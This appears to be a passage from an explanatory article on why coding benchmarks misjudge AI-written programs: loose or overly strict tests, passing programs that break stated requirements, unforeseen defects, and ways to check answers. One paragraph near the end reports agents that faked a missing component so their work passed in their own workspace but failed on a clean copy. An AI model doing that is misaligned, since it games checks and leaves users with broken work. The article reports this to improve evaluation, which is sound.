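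The official tests check the starting value only with automatic scrolling on, so all 30 programs passed. The programs also agreed with each other, so comparing them would not have exposed the gap. Writing out every combination of the two conditions exposes it. Yao and colleagues suggest adding one sentence that defines the flag and an example with automatic scrolling off.

### When the test asks for too much

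An answer that looks correct can also fail because a test checks for an unnecessary detail. Django, a toolkit for building websites, used to crash when someone submitted a date with a very large year. The task, as described, is to stop the crash, but the hidden test passes only if the program returns exactly "0-0-0". A fix that returns the submitted values, as Django already does for other invalid dates, stops the crash but fails the test.

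As with function names, the statement should include "0-0-0" only if other software relies on it. Otherwise the test is at fault, and adding the detail to the prompt would only help the model satisfy a bad test. Dan and colleagues followed a similar rule in their repairs, under which the description must state any behaviour the tests check but shouldn't say how the original solution achieved it. When the tests were at fault, the team generally removed the task rather than change the tests to fit the description.

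Aggarwal and Hu's two judges found overly strict tests in 23% of SWE-bench Verified tasks and 35% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks. The researchers then had a model loosen the tests for the flagged Verified tasks, and 61% of 2,186 programs that had failed now passed. Some of those programs were probably wrong. When the model had to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed programs passed. Most of the programs in this second group that passed came from five tasks. In four of those tasks, the programs the researchers inspected fixed the reported case but missed a related one. After loosening a check, a writer should therefore confirm that it still rejects an answer known to be wrong.

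### Mistakes on clear tasks

On the repaired SWE-Bench Pro, Claude Opus 5 solved all but four of the 642 remaining tasks (99.4%). The smaller Haiku 5.5 solved 87.2%, and 52.9% of a subset of 51 hard tasks. The best models therefore rarely fail a clear task of this kind, although some models may have seen the public solutions in training. The freelance jobs described earlier were harder, and two inexpensive models failed at least a quarter of them even with complete requirements.

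Passing the tests doesn't prove that an answer meets the statement. Yao and colleagues examined 4,487 programs that had passed five benchmarks, including the unrepaired SWE-Bench Pro, and found that 34.4% broke a requirement stated in the prompt or inferred by most models. For each program that did, they produced a test that the program fails and the reference solution passes. The verdicts are still open to dispute, since the full audit had rejected only about half of the 1,863 programs that a cheaper version rejected.

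For example, one task description asked for a new database column in Navidrome, a music server, to record the image files that belong to each album. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote code that found the images but never created the column, so the server had nowhere to store them. The benchmark's only test for the task checked that the program found an image called `cover.jpg`.

### Defects nobody mentioned

Even in a complete statement, a writer can't warn against a problem they haven't thought of. In *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*, Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 212 software changes that did their job but introduced a defect, which developers repaired after a median of 88 days. In one, the testing tool Pytest began to recognise separate Python installations by a marker file. One common kind of installation didn't create that file, so Pytest started collecting tests from other people's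 packages.

Eleven models received the original tasks with no hint of the defects. On average they solved 60.7% of the tasks, but only 14.8% without introducing the defect. When five of the models received a description of the defect, they repaired it in 91.2% of cases, so they could fix the defects but hadn't foreseen them. The cases are harder than average by design, because the human authors and reviewers had missed all of these defects too.

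Patel and colleagues also tried prompting the model to consider edge cases and missing details and, in a separate step, having it review its finished work.

| Model | Prompt | Solved the task | Solved it and avoided the defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Task only | 84.4% | 18.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Consider edge cases | 82.5% | 31.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Review afterwards | 69.8% | 24.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Task only | 77.8% | 24.5% |
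| Claude Opus 5 | Consider edge cases | 75.5% | 32.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Review afterwards | 68.4% | 35.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Task only | 59.9% | 17.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Consider edge cases | 44.8% | 13.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Review afterwards | 57.1% | 18.4% |

Adding one line about edge cases is worthwhile for the two stronger models, which lost only about two points on the original task, but it made Sonnet 5 worse on both measures. The review step lowered the share of tasks solved for every model, so anyone who uses it should rerun the original checks afterwards.

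### What to check in the answer

Answers still need checking after a prompt has been tested. The prompt can give 300 good answers in a row and still have a failure rate of 1%, so a company that runs it 1,000 times a day could send out about ten bad answers daily. The company can keep the automatic checks it wrote for testing and run them on every answer.

The checks should use inputs that don't appear in the statement. One benchmark task asked for a program that moves readers' notes between books and counts the notes it fails to move. GPT-5.6 Sol's program reported one failure whenever anything went wrong, and it passed because the test contained exactly one note that failed to move. A program could also return the three addresses in the email example without removing any duplicates, and testing it on a second list would reveal the error.

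An agent's work also needs checking outside the place where the agent did it. Some agents that Dan and colleagues tested couldn't download a component they needed, so they made a fake one outside the code they submitted. Their programs passed in the agents' workspace but failed on a clean copy. A spreadsheet can be checked in a similar way by opening it on another computer, where a link to a missing file will show up.

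Other errors appear only when someone compares the answer with its sources. A prompt can require every figure in a summary to come from the attached report, but the reader still has to look up the figures to check. When an agent has edited existing work, comparing it with the earlier version also reveals changes that nobody requested. Reviewers should then consider what the checks leave out, since in the Pytest case the new code had passed both its tests and a human review.
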